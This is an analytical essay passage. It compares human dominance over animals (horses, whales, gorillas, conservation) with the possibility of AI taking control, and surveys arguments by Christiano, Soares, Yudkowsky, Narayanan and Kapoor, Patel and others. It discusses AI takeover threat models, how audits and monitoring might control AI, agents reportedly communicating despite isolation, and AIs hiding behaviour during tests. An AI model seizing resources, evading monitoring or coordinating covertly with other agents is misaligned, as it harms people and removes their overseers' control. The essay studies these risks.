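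The American Horse Council's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) describes a later shift in the use of horses from work to racing, sport and riding for pleasure. It reports that yearly Thoroughbred foal registrations rose from about 2,000 in the 1920s to more than 50,000 in the late 1980s. The United States now has 6.65 million horses, according to the American Horse Council's *Economic impact study*, about a quarter as many as worked on farms in 1920. Tractors can't replace most of them because their owners want a horse, not just the work it does.

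### Would people trade with ants?

Horses never bargained with people over their hay, and an animal that could bargain might do better. Some people hope that humans could trade with a powerful AI. A common objection is that people don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade with Ants*, Grace (2023) argues that this is because people can't tell ants what they want or promise to pay for it, not because ants have nothing to offer, as the objection assumes.

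Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase pests off crops or carry glue into cracks. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of sugar a day and might work for $5. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. A colony of meat ants that strips a 1.5-kilogram carcass in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day, probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. Even a simple agreement, in which the ants leave the house and get a plate of honey in the garden, would be better for both sides than poison.

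Grace thinks the comparison with ants fails at the point that matters most, because AI systems can already talk with people. She concedes that another difference is less encouraging, since people can't do many of the things that ants can, but AI may eventually do everything that people can.

Some readers cited honeybees. Beekeepers can't negotiate with bees, but they still get honey and pollination by breeding queens, moving hives and replacing honey with sugar syrup. Bees are useful, so people look after them, but only as far as it is profitable. Horses are an even better example because they can learn what a rider wants and work for rewards. This communication made them easier to use but didn't keep them from being replaced.

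*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* identifies what was missing. In an example from the economist David Ricardo, England needs 100 hours to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine, while Portugal needs 90 and 80. If each country makes one unit of each, England works 220 hours and Portugal 170. If England makes two units of cloth, Portugal makes two of wine, and they trade one for one, they get the same goods for 200 and 160 hours. Both countries save time, even though Portugal makes both products faster.

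But the example assumes that either country can refuse a bad deal and go back to making its own cloth and wine. If England conquered Portugal, it might still put the Portuguese to work making wine, but Ricardo's argument doesn't show how well England would feed them. Horses couldn't refuse either. Being able to communicate makes trade possible, and being useful gives the stronger side a reason to want it, but the weaker side also needs something the stronger side can't simply take.

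A few animals thrive under human dominance. At the Uluwatu temple in Bali, long-tailed macaques steal tourists' glasses and phones and return them in exchange for food. Older monkeys often hold out for better food when they have taken something valuable. They can bargain without language because they hold the stolen item and can climb out of reach. People could easily shoot them and take it back, so the bargaining works only because people choose not to.

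## Does conservation show self-restraint?

The macaques at Uluwatu can bargain because people choose not to shoot them. Governments make a similar choice on a far larger scale when they ban whaling or turn a forest into a national park. If a dominant species tends to limit itself, others might survive under its control. But a ban is good evidence of restraint only if people gave up something they still wanted and could still get, and most whaling ended after whales had become hard to find.

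### Whales before and after the ban

In 1946 the main whaling countries founded the International Whaling Commission to set hunting rules that would conserve whales so the industry could keep killing them. Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026) quotes a campaigner who calls the early commission a "whaler's club". The commission failed to conserve whales even for the industry's benefit. Whalers in the Southern Ocean hunted blue whales until few were left, then relied on fin whales, then on the smaller sei whales, and in the early 1970s turned to minkes, which are smaller still. They killed about 725,000 fin whales in the Southern Hemisphere, according to *Estimated summer abundance and krill consumption of fin whales*.

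The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 for a moratorium on commercial whaling, which began in 1986. It can't punish countries that ignore the ban, and Japan, Norway and Iceland have hunted commercially since then. Even so, Statista's *Whaling no end in sight* reports that the number of whales killed fell from 6,718 in 1986 to 1,213 in 2023. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) describes how five governments' proposal to clear the way for commercial whaling to resume failed on the last day of the commission's 2026 meeting. A plan for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic also failed, as it had several times before.

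But the moratorium came late. Whalers killed roughly 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s, and the annual catch had already dropped by about 90% by 1986. Mongabay attributes that drop to depleted whale populations, new regulations and changing tastes. Some species had collapsed much earlier. *Humpback whale genomes reflect the increased efficiency of commercial whaling* uses DNA to estimate that the Southern Ocean had about 67,000 humpbacks around 1600 and fewer than 1,400 in 1930. This 98% loss occurred more than 30 years before the commission banned humpback hunting in the Southern Hemisphere.

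Humpbacks have recovered best. WWF's *Forty years after the commercial whaling ban* reports that the eastern Australian population has grown from just over 100 in 1963 to about 50,000. Over roughly 60 years, that requires yearly growth of about

ln(50,000 / 100) / 60 ≈ 10%

which is within the 7–12% that the IWC gives for humpbacks in several southern regions.

Antarctic blue whales grow more slowly and started from a worse position. A new assessment puts them at 4,018, up from 418 after the last reported catch in 1973, according to Alaska Native News' *As Antarctic blue whales advance along the road to recovery* (2026). Goodlede's summary of the same study gives a growth rate of about 4.5% a year and warns that the latest estimate is very uncertain. There may once have been 200,000 to 300,000 of these whales. At 4.5% a year, reaching even the lower figure would take

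ln(200,000 / 4,018) / ln(1.045) ≈ 89 years

Ending hunting doesn't protect whales from everything else people do, and countries have found accidental killing harder to stop than hunting. North Pacific humpback numbers roughly doubled between 2002 and 2012, then fell by 20% by 2021. *Bellwethers of change* links the fall to a loss of prey and an extreme marine heatwave. Whalers had severely reduced North Atlantic right whales before the twentieth century, and fewer than 400 were left in the western Atlantic in 2019. The main threats to them now are entanglement in fishing gear and collisions with ships. Mongabay cites an estimate that fishing gear kills more than 300,000 whales, dolphins and porpoises a year. That is about 250 times the 2023 whaling catch, though most of these animals are much smaller than the whales that whalers take.

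### Gorillas and prevented extinctions

Russell's version of the second species argument uses gorillas, and mountain gorillas are one of the best-known conservation successes. They live in two patches of forest in Uganda, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Researchers counted about 250 in the Virunga volcanoes in 1981 and 604 in 2015–16. A 2018 count found another 459 in and around Uganda's Bwindi forest, bringing the total to 1,063.

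This took constant work. Rangers follow some groups every day and remove snares, and vets treat sick or injured animals. In 2011 the biologist Martha Robbins and colleagues reported that Virunga gorilla groups accustomed to people had grown by about 4% a year since the late 1960s, while groups without such close attention had shrunk slightly.

Mountain gorillas are also a tiny minority of gorillas. There are more than 300,000 western lowland gorillas, and their numbers fell by about 2.7% a year between 2005 and 2013. At that rate, the yearly loss is about eight times the mountain gorilla population.

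For birds and mammals in general, the best estimate of what conservation has prevented comes from a 2020 study by Friederike Bolam and colleagues. They asked experts how likely each of the most threatened species would have been to die out without help. They concluded that conservation had prevented 28 to 48 extinctions since 1993, while 15 species had died out or probably had. Without conservation, the number of extinctions would therefore have been

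(15 + 28) / 15 ≈ 2.9 to (15 + 48) / 15 = 4.2 times as high

Nobody can observe what would have happened without help, so these figures depend on the experts' judgement. Comparing places with and without conservation gives firmer evidence. *The positive impact of conservation action* (Langhammer et al., 2024) combined 186 studies containing 665 such trials. The studies cover more than a century of work, according to ASU News. In two thirds of the trials, conservation improved the state of nature or slowed its decline. Controlling invasive species, protecting or restoring habitat and managing its use sustainably all had large effects.

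"Slowed its decline" is a modest standard. If a frog population would have fallen from 1,000 to 500 without a project but fell to 800 with it, the project counts as a success even though there are fewer frogs than before. The sample may also overstate conservation's success, because projects that can afford to measure their results against a comparison site are probably better run than most.

So conservation can usually work while wildlife as a whole continues to decline. University of Oxford's *Landmark study definitively shows conservation actions are effective* (2024) gives a figure of more than 44,000 species at risk of extinction. WWF's Living Planet Index, which follows thousands of vertebrate species, shows an average fall of 73% between 1970 and 2020. That doesn't mean 73% of the animals have gone, because the index gives a small population as much weight as a large one of the same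 species. Suppose one population falls from 100 to 10 and another stays at 10,000. The average used in such indices is

√(0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.32

or a 68% decline, though fewer than 1% of the animals have disappeared. The index is better evidence that many populations have collapsed than that most wild animals have died.

### Protection on paper

In December 2022 nearly all the world's governments agreed to protect 30% of land and 30% of the sea by 2030. When the UN reviewed progress in 2024, protected areas covered 17.6% of land and inland waters and 8.4% of the sea.

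Some of these areas get little protection in practice. In 2018 Manuel Dureuil and colleagues found that boats were dragging nets along the sea floor in 59% of the European marine protected areas they examined. On average, this trawling was 1.4 times as intense inside the protected areas as outside. Another study that year found that about a third of protected land was under intense pressure from farms, roads, towns and other human uses.

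Governments also tend to protect land that few people want. A 2009 study of 147 countries by Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff found that protected areas were mostly higher, steeper and farther from roads and cities than other land. A park on a cold mountainside might lose hardly any animals even without protection.

Conservation spending also falls well short of what is needed. The Paulson Institute and two partners estimated in 2020 that the world spent $124–143 billion on conserving nature in 2019 and needed to spend $722–967 billion a year by 2030. Governments meanwhile spent $274–542 billion a year on farming, forestry and fishing subsidies that harm wildlife, roughly two to four times total conservation spending.

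### Why people hold back

Self-interest can favour destroying a species that breeds slowly, as the mathematician Colin Clark showed for whaling in 1973. Suppose a whale population is worth $100 million and grows by 4% a year. Whalers who take only the growth earn $4 million a year. If they kill all the whales and invest the money at 7%, they earn $7 million a year. In practice, the last whales cost so much to find that hunters often give up before the species is extinct, but by then few whales are left.

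Self-interest protects nature better when people depend on a whole ecosystem. In the 1990s New York City paid to protect the hills that supply its water, because a filtration plant would have cost at least $6 billion. The payments protect the forest, but the city's need for water gives it no reason to care about a rare salamander living there. Tourism can make a single species valuable. Rwanda charges foreign visitors $1,500 for about an hour with mountain gorillas, and some of the money goes to nearby villages. Gorillas benefit from being useful, as cattle do, and would be less safe if tourists lost interest.

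People protect some animals because they find them beautiful or feel affection for them, even though nobody needs them. An album of humpback songs sold widely in 1970 and helped turn people against whaling. But people favor some animals over others. In 2025 the ecologist Benoit Guénard and colleagues examined about 14,600 conservation projects and found that vertebrates received about 83% of the money. About 29% of the funding for species went to species that were not threatened.

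Moral concern is harder to measure because it overlaps with affection. Self-interest and beauty don't easily explain why some people pay to protect species they will never see and don't find attractive. Law and public pressure restrain people who don't share the concern. Australia won a case against Japan's Antarctic whaling at the International Court of Justice in 2014. Japan left the whaling commission in 2019 and stopped hunting in the Antarctic, though it still hunts in its own waters.

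### Does restraint grow with wealth?

Richer people can more easily afford to leave a forest standing, and they often know more about what is in it. The history of whaling partly fits this. Petroleum replaced whale oil in lamps, and vegetable oils replaced it in margarine, so most rich countries could give up whaling easily. Yet Japan and Norway are rich and still hunt whales, which suggests that having substitutes mattered more than wealth.

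Comparisons between countries don't show a simple link with wealth either. In 2017 Peter Lindsey and colleagues scored countries on how much they did for large mammals, based on how widely the animals lived, how much of their range was protected, and conservation spending relative to national income. Botswana, Namibia and Tanzania ranked highest, and the United States ranked nineteenth. The index favours countries that still have many large mammals, but this is partly justified because several richer countries had exterminated theirs.

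Knowledge helps when people don't realise what they are destroying, as with China's campaign against sparrows, but it doesn't determine what they will give up to protect a species. In 1978 the US Supreme Court stopped work on a nearly finished dam in Tennessee to protect the snail darter, a small fish. Congress exempted the dam from the law the following year. The European Union weakened its protection of wolves in 2025, after they had spread back across much of the continent and were killing tens of thousands of farm animals a year.

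Restraint seems more closely related to how much people give up by conserving than to how wealthy they are. Wealth and technology can reduce that loss by providing substitutes, but they can also increase it by making a forest more valuable as a mine or a plantation.

### How much kindness would be enough?

If restraint depends on how much one must give up, a very powerful being might spare weaker ones because it would lose so little by doing so. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this argument in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), a post by Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares had argued that an AI indifferent to people would kill them because it could use the resources they depend on. Horses survived the car only because some people like them, and Soares thinks making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

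Christiano guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. People would give up more than a trillionth of theirs for many causes, including the environment. With world output at about $100 trillion a year, a trillionth is

$100,000,000,000,000 × 10⁻¹² = $100

The 2019 spending on conservation was about 0.15% of world output, more than a billion times that share. On this view, an agent spares a weaker one whenever

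share of resources it would give up > share that sparing the other costs

A farmer who would give up 0.1% of his income for frogs would still drain a marsh if doing so raised his income by 5%. Lost habitat is weak evidence against Christiano's claim because saving it often costs far more than a trillionth of what people have. A better test is a species that people could have saved for almost nothing. In 1844, hunters on an Icelandic island killed the last known breeding pair of great auks, large flightless seabirds, reportedly for a dealer who wanted specimens. Humanity could easily have outbid the dealer, but nobody made an offer on its behalf. Slight concern shared by all of humanity may not save a species unless someone can act on it in time.

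According to an answer in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* (2024), people devote some resources to animal welfare, but far more to things that animals would hate, such as factory farms. A little kindness won't protect the weaker party if the stronger one has other desires that harm it. Christiano accepts that an AI might have such desires, and claims only that complete indifference is an unlikely reason for it to kill everyone.

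In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares (2022) doubts that an AI would have even a little kindness. He argues that kindness spread because it helped human ancestors form alliances and so have more children. Another mind could win allies through a record of honesty, without caring about them. People may also feel others' pain because they use the same mental machinery to imagine other minds as to track their own, and an AI might have no such overlap. Even if training produced some kindness, the AI might later notice that it applied only to people in view, and resolve the inconsistency by dropping the kindness instead of extending it.

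Christiano replied in a comment on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (Soares, 2023) that the many accidents behind human kindness are a reason to expect other accidents to produce it elsewhere. Humans are the only example so far of a mind this capable, and they turned out at least slightly kind. He thinks one example can't justify near-certainty that the next such mind won't be kind at all.

Conservation history complicates both positions. The first national park dates from 1872, and people who hunted whales in 1930 had much the same genes as people who watch them today. Evolution may have made concern for other species possible, but culture largely determined whether people acted on it. Human kindness therefore depends less on genes than Soares's argument suggests, and is less reliable than a fixed trait would be.

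Soares's other reply is that people who preserve nature may reshape it to suit themselves, for example by trying to end the suffering of wild animals. An AI that cared about something like humans might likewise replace them with a version it preferred. Conservationists already do some reshaping of nature. In 1987 they captured the last wild California condors, bringing the captive flock to 27, and bred the birds in zoos. There are now more than 500, many living in the wild with numbered tags. In 2024 the US government approved killing up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years to try to save spotted owls.

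Christiano answers that most people would try something else if they found that their help horrified its recipients. People could also tell an AI what they wanted, which owls can't do. But objecting to unwanted help doesn't always stop it. From the 1880s to the 1990s, Canada sent about 150,000 Indigenous children to residential schools despite their parents' protests, and officials presented the schools as being for the children's benefit.

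During the exchange, Soares came somewhat closer to thinking that a misaligned AI might keep and alter people instead of killing them. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%. He thought the most likely cause was AIs fighting one another, since an AI at war might not be able to accept even the small delay of keeping the Earth habitable.

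## How much of this carries over to AI?

Whether an AI would spare people matters only if it could take control from them. Humans gained control over other species through a combination of reasoning, inherited knowledge, cooperation among large numbers of strangers, and hands. AI systems already have some of these advantages, and surpass people in a few respects, but they still depend on people for nearly everything physical.

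### Can machines inherit culture?

In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2016) argues that people overestimate the danger from intelligent machines because they overestimate how much intelligence contributed to human success. If culture explains most of that success, a machine with enormous processing power but no culture might not outcompete people.

Part of Levy's evidence is that people copy even when a little thought would work better. In a 1993 experiment, someone used a rake with its teeth pointing down to pull in sweets, many of which slipped through the gaps. Chimpanzees turned the rake over and used the solid edge, while children tended to copy the clumsy method. Levy infers that copying must usually be beneficial, or people would not have evolved such a strong tendency to do it.

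But current AI also starts by copying. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of human writing, which teaches it much of what people have recorded. It can explain how to make cassava safe without having invented or tried the method. Current models therefore differ from the machine without culture that Levy thought unthreatening.

Levy foresaw this, and suggested that an AI could learn human techniques from digitised books and newspapers. He thought it would also have to add to that knowledge because the world keeps changing, but he saw no obstacle in principle to that either. He was less sure that text can convey every practical skill. For example, a model could read everything ever written about sewing caribou skins and still be bad at controlling a robot to sew them.

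Adding to culture may also be slower than absorbing it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discusses how AI learns in slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, his 2025 essay with Sayash Kapoor. He says that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, the cars' slow progress shows only that current AI needs far more practice than people do.

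Which side is right depends on the kind of knowledge. A computer can check a proof, and AI systems have already solved famous mathematical problems without doing experiments. A trial of a heart drug can take years however clever its designers are, because researchers have to wait to see which patients fall ill.

Levy also thinks AIs would have a reason to keep people around. People look hard for evidence in favour of their own ideas and against their rivals' ideas, so a group with varied opinions tests each idea more thoroughly than any one member would. AIs might value human thinkers for that variety. This is weak protection, since Levy accepts that AIs might simulate the variety instead. Plant breeders value the genes of wild wheat and keep many of them as seeds in freezers, and AIs could similarly value the variety in human thinking without leaving people in charge.

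### Teams of copies

A human expert can't pass on a skill perfectly, so in Henrich's model it can take hundreds or thousands of people to preserve a difficult skill. Developers can copy a trained AI model exactly, so one copy is enough to preserve its abilities. But exact copying can't produce improvements by chance, so they have to come from further training.

Copies of a model also don't automatically share what they learn while working, because using a model normally doesn't change its internal settings. But they can leave notes for one another, and developers can use the results of their work to train the next version.

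Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs no cleverer than people could be dangerous through numbers alone. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so a developer who has just finished training one could run a huge number of copies on the same machines. Suppose training takes 10³⁰ calculations and each copy needs 10¹⁴ a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the same amount of computing could run

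10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 320 million copies for a year

Both inputs are guesses about a human-level AI, and either could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Copies of an AI model might find it easier than people to cooperate. A person can gain by staying at home while his neighbours build a fish trap, because he cares more about his own dinner and day off than about theirs. Copies that all want the largest total catch don't have that reason to stay at home. However, companies give copies of the same model different instructions, so the copies won't necessarily want the same thing.

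Copies of an AI model also tend to make the same mistakes. Three independent reviewers who each miss an error 10% of the time will all miss it only 0.1% of the time, but if three copies all tend to miss the same errors, the second and third may catch nothing the first one missed.

AI agents may also cooperate when nobody wants them to. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents had communicated with one another even though they were supposed to be isolated.

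### What AI still needs from people

Copying a model is quick, but a copy can't run without chips and electricity. Hardware sets AI's carrying capacity, and faster copying doesn't raise it, just as dividing faster doesn't give bacteria more food. People still mine the metals, build the power stations and repair the data centres that AI depends on. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on thousands of suppliers.

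An AI without a body could still act on the physical world. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a powerful AI that exists only on computers but can order materials, direct experiments, give people instructions and operate robots. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that industry would first have to build the robots and refit its factories, but doesn't consider this insurmountable.

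*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) divides power into five kinds: economic, physical, authority over institutions, control of knowledge, and control of the stories people hear. It finds AI's power most obvious in the last two. Human power over gorillas is mainly physical, since people have guns and chainsaws. But one kind of power can lead to another, as when an army uses an AI's analysis to choose its targets.

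Needing people wouldn't necessarily stop AI from taking control. Farmers need their cattle and still decide when to kill them. Being needed gives the weaker side power only if it can withhold what the stronger side needs, which human workers can do. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, points out that companies, governments and armies fail if enough people walk out, and that most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians. Automation would remove this check. Fisher is worried about human leaders seizing power, but an AI in charge of an automated army wouldn't face the check either.

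People may not stay useful to a future AI. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* presents the writer Gregory Stock's view that such an AI would have no need to get rid of people because they are so useful to it. But horses were useful to farmers in 1900, and machines later replaced most of them.

### Does power come from intelligence or tools?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison between species that the second species argument starts from. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes and disputes, they argue that intelligence is too poorly defined to rank species on a single scale, and that power is what matters anyway. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment and say it has grown because of technology.

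Their later guide to *AI as Normal Technology* adds that human intelligence is special because people have mastered tools, including AI, not because of biology. Better AI therefore makes people more capable too, so the relevant contest is between AI and people who use AI, not between AI and people without tools.

Human history supports much of this. A hunter 100,000 years ago had a brain about as big as a modern engineer's but couldn't have drained a marsh. The argument is weakest where it moves from past tools to AI. A chainsaw adds to human power because it does nothing until someone picks it up, but an AI agent can carry out a long series of actions by itself. The person working with an AI can also become unnecessary. For some years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a strong player working with a program could beat the program alone, but today the player adds little or nothing.

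Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI far exceeds people at chess, but think few important tasks are like chess. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits how well anyone can forecast, and that the best people are already near that limit. The AI Futures Project agrees that there must be a limit, but sees no reason for it to be at the human level. Researchers found unusually good forecasters from the 1980s onwards, and better ways of combining forecasts then improved on those forecasters' results.

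The AI Futures Project also mocks the complaint that nobody can define intelligence precisely. It argues that size is hard to define too, since a snake can be longer than a person but much thinner, yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger than either. This is a good answer to that complaint, but it doesn't answer the separate claim that power comes from tools and institutions, because an AI could be far more intelligent than anyone and still have no access to a factory.

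That separate claim is central to how Narayanan and Kapoor think about safety. They argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a smarter model would still need a regulator's approval to sell a drug. They also think that people can use measures such as audits and monitoring to control AI even if its goals don't match human goals, and that this doesn't look particularly hard.

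The AI Futures Project thinks such measures will help while AI is about as capable as people, but not for long after that. It compares the problem to computer security, where a good password stops most criminals but not a determined spy agency. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to lose

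Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI take the opposite view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their central claim, as AI Frontiers (2025) summarises it, is that anyone who builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, and that this would threaten human survival.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe intelligence as the ability to predict the world and steer it towards chosen outcomes. Humans are unusual because they can do this in almost any setting, and Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason why machines couldn't do it much better. Developers train an AI until it behaves well rather than writing its goals line by line, so it may end up with goals that nobody intended. Most such goals would be easier to achieve with resources that people need.

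One of the machine's advantages would be speed. A transistor can switch at least a billion times a second, while a neuron might fire a hundred times. Even if it takes 1,000 switches to do the work of one firing, the machine could think

1,000,000,000 / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000 times as fast

At that rate it would do 27 years of thinking in a day. But however fast it thought, gut bacteria in a dish would still take 20 minutes to divide. An AI that needed the results of an experiment would therefore spend most of its 27 years waiting, unless it could predict them or had other work to do.

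The book explains why people might not see defeat coming by comparing them to Aztecs who watched Spanish ships arrive and had no way of guessing what a gun could do. The example supports the claim that unfamiliar technology can overwhelm a powerful society, but it is poor evidence about intelligence because the Spanish had no better brains than the Aztecs. The Spanish had steel, horses and guns, and by 1521 they also had tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, and a smallpox epidemic had weakened the Aztecs. Narayanan and Kapoor could use the same conquest to argue that power comes from tools.

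The book's definition of intelligence, like Russell's, makes it almost true by definition that the more intelligent side wins. The book's case is stronger when it relies on specific advantages, such as speed and copying, whose effects people can examine one at a time.

### The collective explanation on both sides

If human power comes from groups, one brilliant AI might be no more dangerous than one brilliant person. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes this case in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). Patel writes that physicists don't run the world, and that Donald Trump's power comes from a government that hundreds of millions of people accept as legitimate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain became an imperial power partly because it had many people like him.

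The economist Glen Weyl holds that superintelligence is collective and has existed for thousands of years (*Rethinking and reframing superintelligence*, Harvard Gazette, 2025). On his view, a new AI would face the combined abilities of human society, including those of people who use other AIs.

The same explanation can support the opposite conclusion, because AIs can form groups too. A reader replied to Patel that a single AI is already a collective, since it can copy itself and share its memories, and that AIs can communicate more easily with one another than with people. If numbers and shared knowledge made an unremarkable ape dominant over other species, they might do the same for AIs with only human-level ability.

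Patel does not find the collective explanation entirely reassuring either. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than one AI outwitting the world. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes how that could go wrong. Suppose a manager takes an hour to approve each of an AI's decisions, and so approves eight in an eight-hour day. A rival that lets its AI decide alone, at one decision a minute, makes 480 in that time. If most of those decisions are good, the cautious firm has to give up its approvals or lose its customers. People then hand over control one decision at a time, without any AI having to seize it.

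If the collective explanation is right, the side with the larger and better-organised group therefore has the advantage. For now, nearly all AIs work inside human groups. An AI that helps a hospital's doctors adds to human power as long as the doctors can overrule it, but it adds much less if only other AIs can check its work and the hospital can't run without AIs.

### A stronger version of the argument

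The second species argument is more convincing if it doesn't treat intelligence as the only cause of human control. A better version would be:

1. Humans gained control over other species by combining an ability to learn and reason with accumulated culture, large-scale cooperation and the physical means to act.
2. AI systems could come to have more of this whole combination than people do.
3. Some of those systems could have goals that keep requiring more resources and give little weight to people.
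4. People could build and rely on such systems without noticing the danger, or notice it too late to stop them.
5. So AI could take control of humanity's future.

Elephants and moths no longer count against the first premise, because elephants lack most of the combination. But the argument can now fail in more ways. Suppose the second, third and fourth premises each have an 80% chance of coming true if the ones before them do. The chance of all three is then 0.8³, or about 51%. At 50% each, it is 12.5%. Animal studies can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because they bear mainly on the first premise.

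Even the first premise relies on a single case. Only humans have acquired this much control over other species, so nobody can remove one ingredient and see whether the rest would have been enough. Conquests of one human society by another provide more cases, but both sides had human bodies and similar desires. Evidence about how much of the combination an AI would need must therefore come from studying AI.

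LeCun points out that AI has no ancestors that fought for rank. It also has none that survived by caring for one another, so its origin can't show whether it would be harmless or merciless. Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect some AIs to seek resources even without an inherited urge, but that depends on how far-reaching their goals are and how they pursue them. Researchers have to test actual systems to find out how they would behave, including whether they hide some behaviour during tests.

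The largest difference from the gorillas' situation, which Carlsmith stresses, is that humans design and deploy the AI that could put them at risk. They can decide whether to build it, what to train it for, what it may connect to and whether to release it.

This advantage is real, but no single person or government holds it. One company can delay a model that seems unsafe while a competitor releases a similar one. The ability to change course may also shrink as people rely more on AI. A shop can switch off the system that answers its emails and lose only an afternoon's business, but a country that had replaced its power grid operators with AI might have to keep using a system it distrusted or face a blackout.
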